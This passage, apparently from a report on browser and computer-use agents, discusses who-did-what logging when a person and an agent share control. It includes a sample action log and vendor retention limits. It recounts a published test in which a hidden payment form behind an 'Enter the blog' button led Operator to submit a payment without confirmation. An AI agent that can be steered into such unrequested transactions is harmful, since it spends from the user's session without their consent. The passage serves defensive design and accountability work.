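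The fresh look also creates a privacy risk, because the agent sees whatever the person left open. If they press "Done" with a private message on the screen, it could end up in the next screenshot. A preview next to the "Done" button, showing what the agent is about to see, would give them a chance to close the message first.

### Establishing afterwards who did what

Suppose the hotel has the wrong date, and the person and the agent's developer disagree about who caused it. A record that "15 May" became "14 May" just before the booking doesn't help unless it shows who made the change. Each action needs a label, as in this example:

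| Time | Actor | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Agent | Entered "14 May" as the arrival date |
| 10:03:40 | Person | Typed in the password field (contents not kept) |
| 10:04:25 | Person | Changed the arrival date to "15 May" |
| 10:05:10 | Person | Pressed "Done" |
| 10:05:24 | Agent | Changed the arrival date to "14 May" |
| 10:05:31 | Agent | Pressed "Book" |

Without the middle column, the fifth entry could look like the person changing their mind. An investigator might work out who acted from the times of the takeover and handback, but this fails if an action the agent had already queued arrives just after the takeover. It also fails when the person and the agent can work at the same time, because neither has a period of sole control. The software should therefore label each action with who took it when it sends the action, because the hotel's site can't reliably add that label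 later.

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025), a review by a team at Microsoft, found that agents act with the user's privileges and that logs and outside services can't reliably show whether the user or the agent took an action. The review lists this problem among seven kinds of risk.

In one test, a blog page had an "Enter the blog" button placed over a hidden payment form. Asked to enter the blog and summarise the latest post, Operator clicked the button and submitted a simulated payment from the logged-in session without asking for confirmation. In the resulting logs, the click was indistinguishable from one by the user.

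OpenAI has since added mitigations for the vulnerabilities the team reported. Jones and colleagues say they found the same kinds of weakness in other agents but don't name those agents, so it's hard to judge how widespread the problem is. The finding about attribution is still plausible for most websites, because it follows from the agent using the person's account.

They recommend a cryptographic tag on every agent action so that others can verify where it came from. They also want agents to have limited permissions that the user can revoke, instead of the user's own credentials. A tag would help the hotel only if its site could read and store it. The agent's provider could keep a labelled log without the hotel's help, but in a dispute with the provider, the person would have to trust the provider's own record.

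Even a correct label can leave out something important. In the blog test, the label would show that the agent clicked, but not that the page had deceived it. If the person had approved a booking, "Agent pressed 'Book'" would leave out that approval. The log should therefore link the action to the approval and keep the date and price the person saw when approving it. The label "Person" may also be too vague, since Browserless lets up to five people open the same link at once.

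Product records can lack much of this. For businesses using ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's compliance logs included the conversations but not the agent's individual actions. Cloudflare's recordings include mouse and keyboard events, but Cloudflare doesn't describe any label showing whether the person or the agent produced them. Developers also have to turn recording on when the session starts, so they can't start it after something goes wrong.

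The records may not last long enough either. Cloudflare deletes its recordings after 30 days, and Browserless keeps replays for one to 90 days, depending on the plan. If someone books in March and discovers on arriving in May that the date is wrong, a 30-day recording will already be gone. A short list of labelled actions, without passwords or page contents, would be less risky to keep until the end of the stay than a full recording.
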